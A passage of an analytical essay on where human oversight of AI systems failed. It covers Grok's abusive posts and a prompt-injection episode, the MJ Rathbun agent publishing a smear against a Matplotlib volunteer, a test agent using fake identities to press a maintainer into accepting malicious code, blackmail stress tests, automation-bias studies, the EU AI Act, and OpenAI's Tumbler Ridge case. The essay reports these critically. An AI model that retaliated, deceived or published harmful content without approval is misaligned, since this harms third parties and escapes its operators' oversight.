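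Governments reacted quickly, though not mainly to the threats against Stancil. A Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok on 9 July, and Turkey blocked some of its content after it insulted President Erdoğan. Insults to a president are a much weaker reason to block a chatbot than threats against a private person. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive comments about Polish politicians. In their letter of 21 July, American lawmakers concentrated on antisemitism and wrote that xAI's review before release had "clear and significant gaps", which they inferred from the posts without having seen xAI's procedures.

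### Grok's record in 2026

xAI's stated procedures became more formal after July. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI wrote that it monitors public interaction with Grok on X and responds rapidly to risks. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) promises a full assessment of systemic risks at least once a year and says that xAI "may" run smaller evaluations in between. A yearly assessment is of limited use for a bot whose instructions can change overnight.

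Users could still get Grok to post abuse publicly by asking for it. Sky Sports reported that when users asked for "vulgar" comments about football clubs in March 2026, Grok mocked fatal disasters and falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". Some were still visible after the clubs complained, according to Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*.

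In August users manipulated Grok into falsely accusing Musk of a serious crime and calling for his killing. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok had repeated inflammatory text from users' profiles. This resembles the July 2025 failure more closely than the football posts do, because the bot again echoed hostile material it found on X. The "glitch" in the headline is Grok's own explanation, which is poor evidence of the cause.

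Grok's largest scandal began in December 2025, when users had it alter photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised pictures. Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. Virginia alleges that the company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, left out standard safeguards and that its published system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company blames "bad actors" and says it tightened its protections promptly. If Virginia quotes the prompt correctly, publishing it gave outsiders evidence but did not prevent the harm.

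No public report shows the old instructions returning, so the July 2025 fix may well have held. The wider checks look much weaker, since Grok kept producing public abuse of real people on request. A small safety team may be one reason. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that the team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She also found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Act and that none of them assessed Grok. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

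## An AI agent's public attack on a software volunteer in 2026

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer who had just rejected its code. An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools, such as publishing a page, with little or no step-by-step approval. Users had asked Grok for its violent posts about Will Stancil, but it is still unclear whether anyone asked for the article about Shambaugh.

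This case differs from Bing's threats to people who were chatting with it. Shambaugh was not one of the agent's users, and the article put public pressure on him by attacking his reputation, not by threatening him.

### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. Its maintainers therefore require any new code to have a human behind it who can show that they understand the change.

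The agent offered to replace one function with a faster alternative. According to its blog post of 10 February, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first used a script to replace all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and the project's automatic build failed almost immediately. It later limited the change to three places it considered safe and measured a 36% cut in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

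Shambaugh closed the request. In a comment reproduced in DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, he pointed out that the agent's own website identified it as an AI and that the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib had labelled the task a "good first issue". Shambaugh had found the possible speedup himself and written it up for beginners to practise on, which took him longer than making the change would have. Fast code from an agent did not serve that purpose. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the machine and was not worth adding, whoever wrote it.

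About half an hour after the closure, the agent posted a comment with a link to its article about him.

### How an agent acts

A chatbot's reply goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. With an agent, a program carries out some of the model's output as commands:

1. The program gives the model its instructions and a task.
2. The model writes a command, such as a search for someone's past work.
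3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the context window.
4. The model writes the next command, and the cycle repeats.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier that people can run on their own computers. The agent's log of the dispute, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists some of the commands it ran. The agent fetched Shambaugh's profile from GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers share their code, and searched his contributions. It then uploaded the article to its website and posted the link under the closed request.

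Programmers use all of these commands every day, so a filter for dangerous commands would probably have found nothing wrong. The harm came from what the agent published. To prevent it, somebody would have had to read the article before it went online, but the agent could publish without anyone's permission.

### The article and the apology

The agent's article, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", ran to about 1,100 words. The agent accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy because he had rejected its 36% speedup even though the project had accepted a 25% speedup from him. It claimed to know what he was thinking, writing that AI threatened his sense of his own value and accusing him of protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it also searched the internet for personal information about him and presented hallucinated details as fact. He calls the article defamatory.

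In its log, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned. It also planned to check whether the volunteer responded.

The agent then posted an apology on its blog, dated 11 February, the same date as the log. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves the text. The agent wrote that it had "crossed a line", that its response had been "personal and unfair", and that it should have asked for clarification.

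The apology is poor evidence that anything had changed, since a model will readily generate one when given a page of criticism. The attack stayed online afterward, although the agent could delete its own posts. It had already deleted and reposted its comment to Shambaugh to fix a wrong link. The agent also kept submitting code to other projects.

### What the operator did

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to find projects, submit code and answer comments. The agent also kept a blog so the operator could read about its work there instead of receiving messages.

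The operator described sending the agent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent at least sometimes brought its exchanges to a person, who told it to handle them itself. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. The operator says that when the agent reported the negative reaction, the only reply was "you should act more professional".

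The agent then ran for six more days, and the operator has not explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The operator's precautions mostly protected the operator. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data, but nothing similar limited what it could publish about other people. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing.

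### A "scientific programming God"

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. The model reads this file at the start of each session, much like a system prompt, but the agent can also edit it.

The version the operator published opens by telling the agent that it is important and "a scientific programming God!" It later tells the agent to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it is right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it tells the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and says everything else is fair game.

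Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. He found no sign of elaborate prompt manipulation, and the file contains no instructions to be malicious. In his experience, ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when someone asks on their websites. The comparison is rough because refusals depend on the wording, and a request to argue against unfair treatment might well succeed.

### Who decided on the attack?

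The agent may have attacked Shambaugh without anyone suggesting it, its instructions may have invited the attack, or a person may have ordered it. Shambaugh published the evidence he had for each possibility, including an activity record that he compiled with help from a reader:

| Evidence | What it supports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack 8 hours in | Software was doing the work | The operator could send it a message at any time |
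| Long posts in quick succession, in a style unlike the operator's | AI wrote the article | One sentence from a person could have prompted it |
| The line about not standing down | The instructions invited a fight | The operator could have invented or altered the file |
| The operator's denial | Nobody ordered the attack | It is anonymous, self-interested and lacks private logs |
| Six days before the operator came forward | The operator wanted the attack or enjoyed the result | An operator who was embarrassed or paying little attention might also have waited |
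| A cryptocurrency named after the agent | Someone had a financial motive | It appeared only after the story spread, and Shambaugh suspects outsiders |

The agent also published a copy of SOUL.md, which matches the operator's except that it lacks the last few lines. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the operator had access to the agent's blog and could have supplied both copies.

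Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without the operator directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. These numbers are his own judgement, and he was the target, but he also gives the evidence against his view. The 5% may be slightly low, because an early Tsinghua University study he cites estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people posing as bots. But a person posing as this agent would have had to stay active from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the 54% may include people who merely prompted a real agent.

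The 20% is harder to reduce because nearly all the public evidence shows that software wrote and posted the article, which would also be true if the operator had typed "hit back at him". The private messages between the operator and the agent could settle whether the operator gave such an instruction, but the operator has released only a few quotations from them.

If nobody ordered the attack, the difference between saying that the agent chose it and saying that its instructions encouraged it is partly one of wording, because the instructions were part of the text the model was continuing. That text apparently also included a rejection that cited the agent's identity as an AI. Angry posts by rejected contributors are common online, so the model had plenty of examples to imitate. But the instructions also discouraged an attack, since publicly attacking a volunteer plainly breaks the file's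 one rule about behaviour.

Who wrote the combative lines matters more. Some look human-written, including the one that begins "Your a scientific programming God!", while others look AI-written. The operator could not say when the line about standing down was added. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it and an instruction to inform the user of any change. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, where it could have picked up new material. If the agent added the line, either it did not tell the operator or the operator took no notice.

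Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of the file, the agent changed other parts, and nobody specifically ordered the attack. This explanation fits the evidence best, but it hardly excuses the operator, who gave an agent with those instructions the means to publish and told it not to ask before responding.

### Pressure on maintainers in tests

A similar case in August 2026 came from a cybersecurity test rather than ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that an agent had tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Alspach (2026) stresses in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that nobody had told the agent to deceive people. The agents in these tests ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic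 and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

The test makes it more plausible that MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh without an order, because it is another example of an agent pressuring a maintainer without being asked to. It can't establish what happened in February, since the instructions and the task were different.

Shambaugh compares his case to an earlier stress test by Anthropic, in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Mawson (2026), in *AI breaks through to the other side*, reports that the company tested 16 models. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, but Shambaugh replies that the threat is "no longer theoretical". However, MJ Rathbun published its accusations at once and never offered to withhold them in return for something, as a blackmailer would. The case is therefore an example of a smear, and is weaker evidence about whether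 deployed agents will blackmail people.

### How readers reacted

The article failed to get the code accepted, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. His estimate is only an impression, and people who comment on such disputes are not typical readers. It is still believable, because checking the agent's claims took much more effort than reading them.

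The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story and quoted Shambaugh several times using words he had never written. It admitted that AI had produced the quotations and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh blocks AI programs from reading his blog, and he guesses that a chatbot could not open the page and made up plausible quotations.

The volunteer was unusually well prepared. He knew how OpenClaw worked, recognised at once that the article's author was an agent and not an obsessive person who might come after him, and had already removed his details from the companies that sell personal data. He also had hours to spend on a reply that day. Someone without those advantages could have found the article much more frightening. A future employer's AI system might still find it and treat its claims as true.

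The AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's first post. The database's title for the incident uses "allegedly" to describe the agent's publication of the article. The publication is well documented, but the caution makes sense for the claim that the agent acted alone.

### Finding the person responsible

No company had full control over MJ Rathbun, whereas Microsoft could limit Bing's conversations overnight and xAI could switch off its public bot. OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and its agents can run on open models that no company monitors. GitHub could have closed the agent's account, but the program would have kept running on the operator's machine.

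Shambaugh wrote that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer such an agent runs on, which is probably too strong. He later found clues to the operator's location himself, but didn't publish them because he wanted to avoid a witch hunt. GitHub and any company that charged for the agent's model would also normally have account or payment records, which a court might order them to hand over. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive for a volunteer, and an operator who uses only free models may leave far fewer records.

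The operator eventually came forward but remains anonymous. Shambaugh therefore knows roughly what happened, but he does not know whom to hold responsible. He asked for the agent to be shut down, and it stopped its activity on GitHub. He also asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record.

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identified, make operators liable and let people trace an agent to its owner. Platforms would have to enforce these rules. Tracing would help most with careless operators who use ordinary accounts. A malicious operator could give false details, and a platform that checked everyone's identity would also expose human contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

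Software projects can set their own rules without waiting for a law. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now forbids outside bots and agents from interacting directly with the project, including by commenting, and asks contributors to disclose their use of AI. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another widely used Python project, bars agents from submitting code on their own and requires a human to check it first. These rules save maintainers work and make a refusal easier to justify. But when a maintainer enforces them, as Shambaugh did, they can't stop an agent from publishing an article on its own website.

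## Where human oversight failed in each case

MJ Rathbun's operator could have read the article about Shambaugh before it went online, but had told the agent not to ask. In most of the earlier cases, too, someone had a warning or could have had one. The last column of the table shows where oversight failed: testing before release, the recipient's check of the output, monitoring of live use, or stopping the system.

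| Case | Warning | Who had it | Who could act | Time to act | Where oversight failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Avianca's reply that it could not find the cases | Schwartz | Schwartz, LoDuca | 71 days to an admission | Recipient's check |
| *Leiske* | The defendants' notice of false quotations | Rollo | Rollo | One day, but the correction kept the false law | Recipient's check |
| Eliza | Messages about suicide | No person known; Chai logged chats | Chai | No known action before the death | Testing, monitoring |
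| Tessa | An unsuitable answer in early 2023 (Cass's account) | NEDA, Cass | NEDA, Cass | Months, then under a day after Maxwell's screenshots | Testing |
| Sewell Setzer | Messages about suicide (alleged) | No person known | Character Technologies | Teen chat ban announced 20 months after his death | Testing, monitoring |
| Adam Raine | 377 flagged messages (alleged) | OpenAI's software (alleged) | OpenAI | Parental controls five months after his death | Monitoring |
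| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Testers' sense that it was slightly off (admitted) | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | About three days after release | Testing |
| Bing Chat | A user's complaint in November 2022 (replies unauthenticated) | A Microsoft forum representative | Microsoft | 86 days to the turn limit | Testing |
| Gemini | None known | Nobody | Google | Not public | Monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | Bad replies seen that morning (admitted) | xAI staff | xAI | At least three hours | Testing, stopping |
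| MJ Rathbun | The agent's report of angry reactions (operator's account) | The operator | The operator | Six more days | Recipient's check, stopping |

The clock starts at a different event in each row, so the times are only roughly comparable.

In the three cases that ended in a death, no public evidence shows that anyone at the company read the chats beforehand, though internal records might show otherwise. If the Raines are right, software flagged Adam's messages for months, but no one was assigned to review the flags.

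The lawyers had the authority and a simple way to check the citations, but LoDuca relied on a colleague who had used ChatGPT and trusted its output, and Rollo left the checking to junior staff. OpenAI made a related mistake in April 2025, when it gave good test scores more weight than its own testers' unease.

Tessa and Grok each went wrong after someone changed a system that was already in use. Neither Cass nor xAI has described a test of the changed system that could have caught the problem.

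Publicity often worked faster than a private warning. Gupta's complaint about Sydney had been on Microsoft's forum for 76 days when Bing Chat launched, but Microsoft limited conversations within ten days of the launch, once the screenshots had spread. Such a warning is easy to overrate in hindsight, since Gupta's was one forum post and nobody has counted the similar complaints that were not followed by harm. The opposing lawyers gave Schwartz a much clearer warning.

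### Experiments on automation bias

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that researchers can measure automation bias by counting how often people abandon a correct judgement for a machine's wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured it this way in 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

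The model's help raised the doctors' accuracy overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. The test of their oversight was the 48 cases where they were right and the model was wrong. They kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did seem to.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive-looking sources at random, so the wrong answers that came with them may have been harder to spot for other reasons. But the study may also understate the problem, because the doctors were told to examine each source, which busy professionals often don't do. A lawyer who reads a false legal principle next to the name of a real case, like *Perconti* in Rollo's brief, is in much the same position as the doctors.

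An older experiment found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product would probably be wrong less often, so its users would face fewer errors but also have less reason to look for them.

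In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected labels they were told came from an AI system. They fixed fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also fixed fewer. The first finding supports making checks easy, for example by linking each citation in a draft to the full court decision.

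Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers. The size of that effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the study's main odds ratio runs from about 6 to 5,868. According to *Trusting the Tool*, there is better support for asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer. A lawyer, for example, could work out the argument from a textbook before asking the chatbot.

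Having a person review a capable model's work does not guarantee a better result than the model alone, because the reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using AI were not clearly better than the AI by itself.

In nearly all these experiments, a professional saw one answer at a time. The findings apply well to *Mata* but barely to Adam Raine's case, because automation bias requires someone looking at the output. They do suggest what might happen if OpenAI hired people to read flagged chats. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people also miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag. If the Raines are right that a classifier gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of 0%, a reviewer who relied on the scores would never have opened it.

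### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

- understand the system's limits and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
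- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Its intended use can also be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex III covers legal research tools meant for judges but not the same tools sold to lawyers. It does not mention companionship, homework help or general conversation, so most general chatbots seem to fall outside Article 14.

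The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its developer presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. ChatGPT could easily meet that description. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out an argument for a narrower reading, in which users define such a tool's purpose by choosing what to use it for. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use the developer intends. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

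Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Systems already on sale when the rules start are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

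General chatbots have a lighter duty under Article 50 of the AI Act, which mainly requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Article 50 took effect in August 2026.

Article 14 would have helped with some of the failures in the table. For example, a working stop procedure might have ended Grok's abuse sooner. But the rule on automation bias only requires that overseers can stay aware of it, and Rollo already knew enough about hallucination to teach other lawyers about it. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. Article 14 also assumes that someone has the job of overseeing the system, but as far as anyone knows, no one except Sewell was present during his chats.

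### How many reviewers would it take?

A common objection to human review is that chatbots have too many users. The numbers are large but not impossible. Suppose people send ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day, and 0.05% of them show signs of suicidal thinking. Both inputs are rough figures from 2025, so the result is an order of magnitude at best:

*2,500,000,000 × 0.0005 = 1,250,000 messages a day*

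*1,250,000 × 30 seconds ÷ 8 hours ≈ 1,300 reviewers*

ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about an eighth between October 2025 and February 2026. If messages grew equally fast, the answer is nearer 1,500. Other ways of organising the work give very different totals:

| What reviewers read | Items a day | Time per item | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged message, 2025 traffic | 1.25 million | 30 seconds | 1,300 |
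| Every flagged message, traffic up an eighth | 1.41 million | 30 seconds | 1,500 |
| Recent chats of each user showing suicidal intent, once a week | 171,000 | 10 minutes | 3,600 |
| The 1% of those users with the sharpest rise in flags | 1,700 | 30 minutes | 110 |

The last two rows start from OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. All four totals are for people on duty each day, so a company whose staff work five days a week would need to employ 40% more people.

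A company of OpenAI's size could hire 1,300 reviewers, but they would not do the job well. Like a filter, each would judge messages one at a time, 960 per shift, and would miss the pattern in Adam's chats. Reading whole conversations would solve that problem but intrude much more on users' privacy. Strangers would read the most intimate chats of more than a million people a week, most of whom are in no immediate danger. If users knew this, some would probably stop confiding in the chatbot, and not all of them would confide in a person instead.

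Ranking users by the trend in their flags seems the best compromise. It would detect the alleged rise in Adam's flagged messages. It would still miss people who never trigger the classifier, and it leaves the reviewer with a hard decision about what to do next.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and sent it to the staff who already reviewed threats to others. The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic. OpenAI confirmed to the news channel CP24 (2026) that staff considered telling the police. They banned the account but did not report it.

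On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

OpenAI has admitted that it banned Van Rootselaar's account and decided not to report it. O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed it, and the company found it only after the attacker's name became public.

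Monitoring therefore worked up to the point of human review. The ban only closed one account, and OpenAI did not share the information outside the company because the case fell below its reporting threshold. OpenAI has since relaxed the threshold, because a user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the account. She dated the expert work behind them to "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have used them to review its earlier bans and might have found this account in time.

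Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). He said the company had agreed to review old cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

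Sam Altman apologised for the failure to alert the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The province sued OpenAI in California in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's claims remain allegations. The same month, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's chats. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) says the magazine did not disclose its sources, so the published chats are weaker evidence than the letter.

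Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received an account of violent chats from a teenager with no stated target or date, and might have done nothing. A low threshold for reporting can also harm people who weren't planning violence. If 10,000 users a year wrote similar things and one went on to kill, reporting them all would give police the names of 9,999 people who were writing fiction, venting or showing off, and armed officers would turn up at some of their homes. The 10,000 is an invented figure, and outsiders can't replace it with a real one because O'Leary's letter doesn't include the number of bans or referrals.

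That gap is a good reason to take seriously the argument in Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should be more open about how they decide when to report users, rather than face a wider duty to report. If companies published their thresholds and referral counts, outsiders could debate the trade-off before the next attack. But transparency alone would not have brought this account to the attention of the police. The trade-off is easier with suicidal users, because a reviewer can offer a counsellor instead of calling the police.

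### Other explanations for the same cases

If human oversight includes every test that a company might have run before release, almost any harm counts as an oversight failure. Under a stricter definition, oversight failed only if a particular person had a warning and could have prevented much of the harm by acting on it. *Mata*, *Leiske*, the April 2025 ChatGPT update and Grok clearly meet this definition, as does Tessa if Cass's account is right. The three deaths do not, because no one at the companies is known to have had a warning. The criticism in those cases must be that the companies never arranged for anyone to receive one, which is partly a criticism of the product.

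Faulty design explains the harms from companion chatbots better than poor supervision does. Chai's scoring system favoured replies that kept people talking, so a reviewer reading Pierre's chats would have been working against the product. An effective age check would have kept Sewell off Character.AI without anyone reading his messages. Design changes also work at all hours and in every conversation. In court filings, however, the missing check explains more than the faulty tool. Better models invent fewer citations, but a lawyer can catch an invented case in minutes whichever model produced it.

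User misuse explains less than the companies claimed. It accounts for much of what went wrong in *Mata* and for some of Grok's posts about Stancil, and OpenAI also blames misuse in Adam's case. But Reddy and Maxwell used their chatbots as intended. Reddy asked homework questions, and Maxwell asked an eating-disorder chatbot about eating disorders. Misuse is also a poor excuse when a company could have predicted it, as xAI could after Microsoft's experience with Tay.

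Commercial pressure is better seen as a cause of weak oversight than as a separate explanation for the harms. A company in a hurry tests less, as the Raines allege OpenAI did before it launched GPT-4o. But some of the same failures happened without a product race. NEDA is a charity, and MJ Rathbun's operator was running what they called a social experiment. Commercial pressure can also speed up fixes, because bad publicity threatens sales.

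The most serious challenge is that every case in the table became public because something went wrong, so oversight was bound to look bad. If reviewers stopped 99 of every 100 harmful replies, only the hundredth would make the news. A few successes are known. Chan and colleagues fixed many of Tessa's scripted replies after reading transcripts, and clinicians corrected Therabot's unsafe messages during its trial. But nobody knows how many such successes there are, so the table can't be used to estimate how often oversight fails.

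Selection bias is less of a concern with evidence about how a company treats all its users. In August 2025, OpenAI described procedures that included human reviewers for threats to others but none for self-harm. Those procedures applied to every ChatGPT user, including the great majority whose chats never reached a court or a newspaper.
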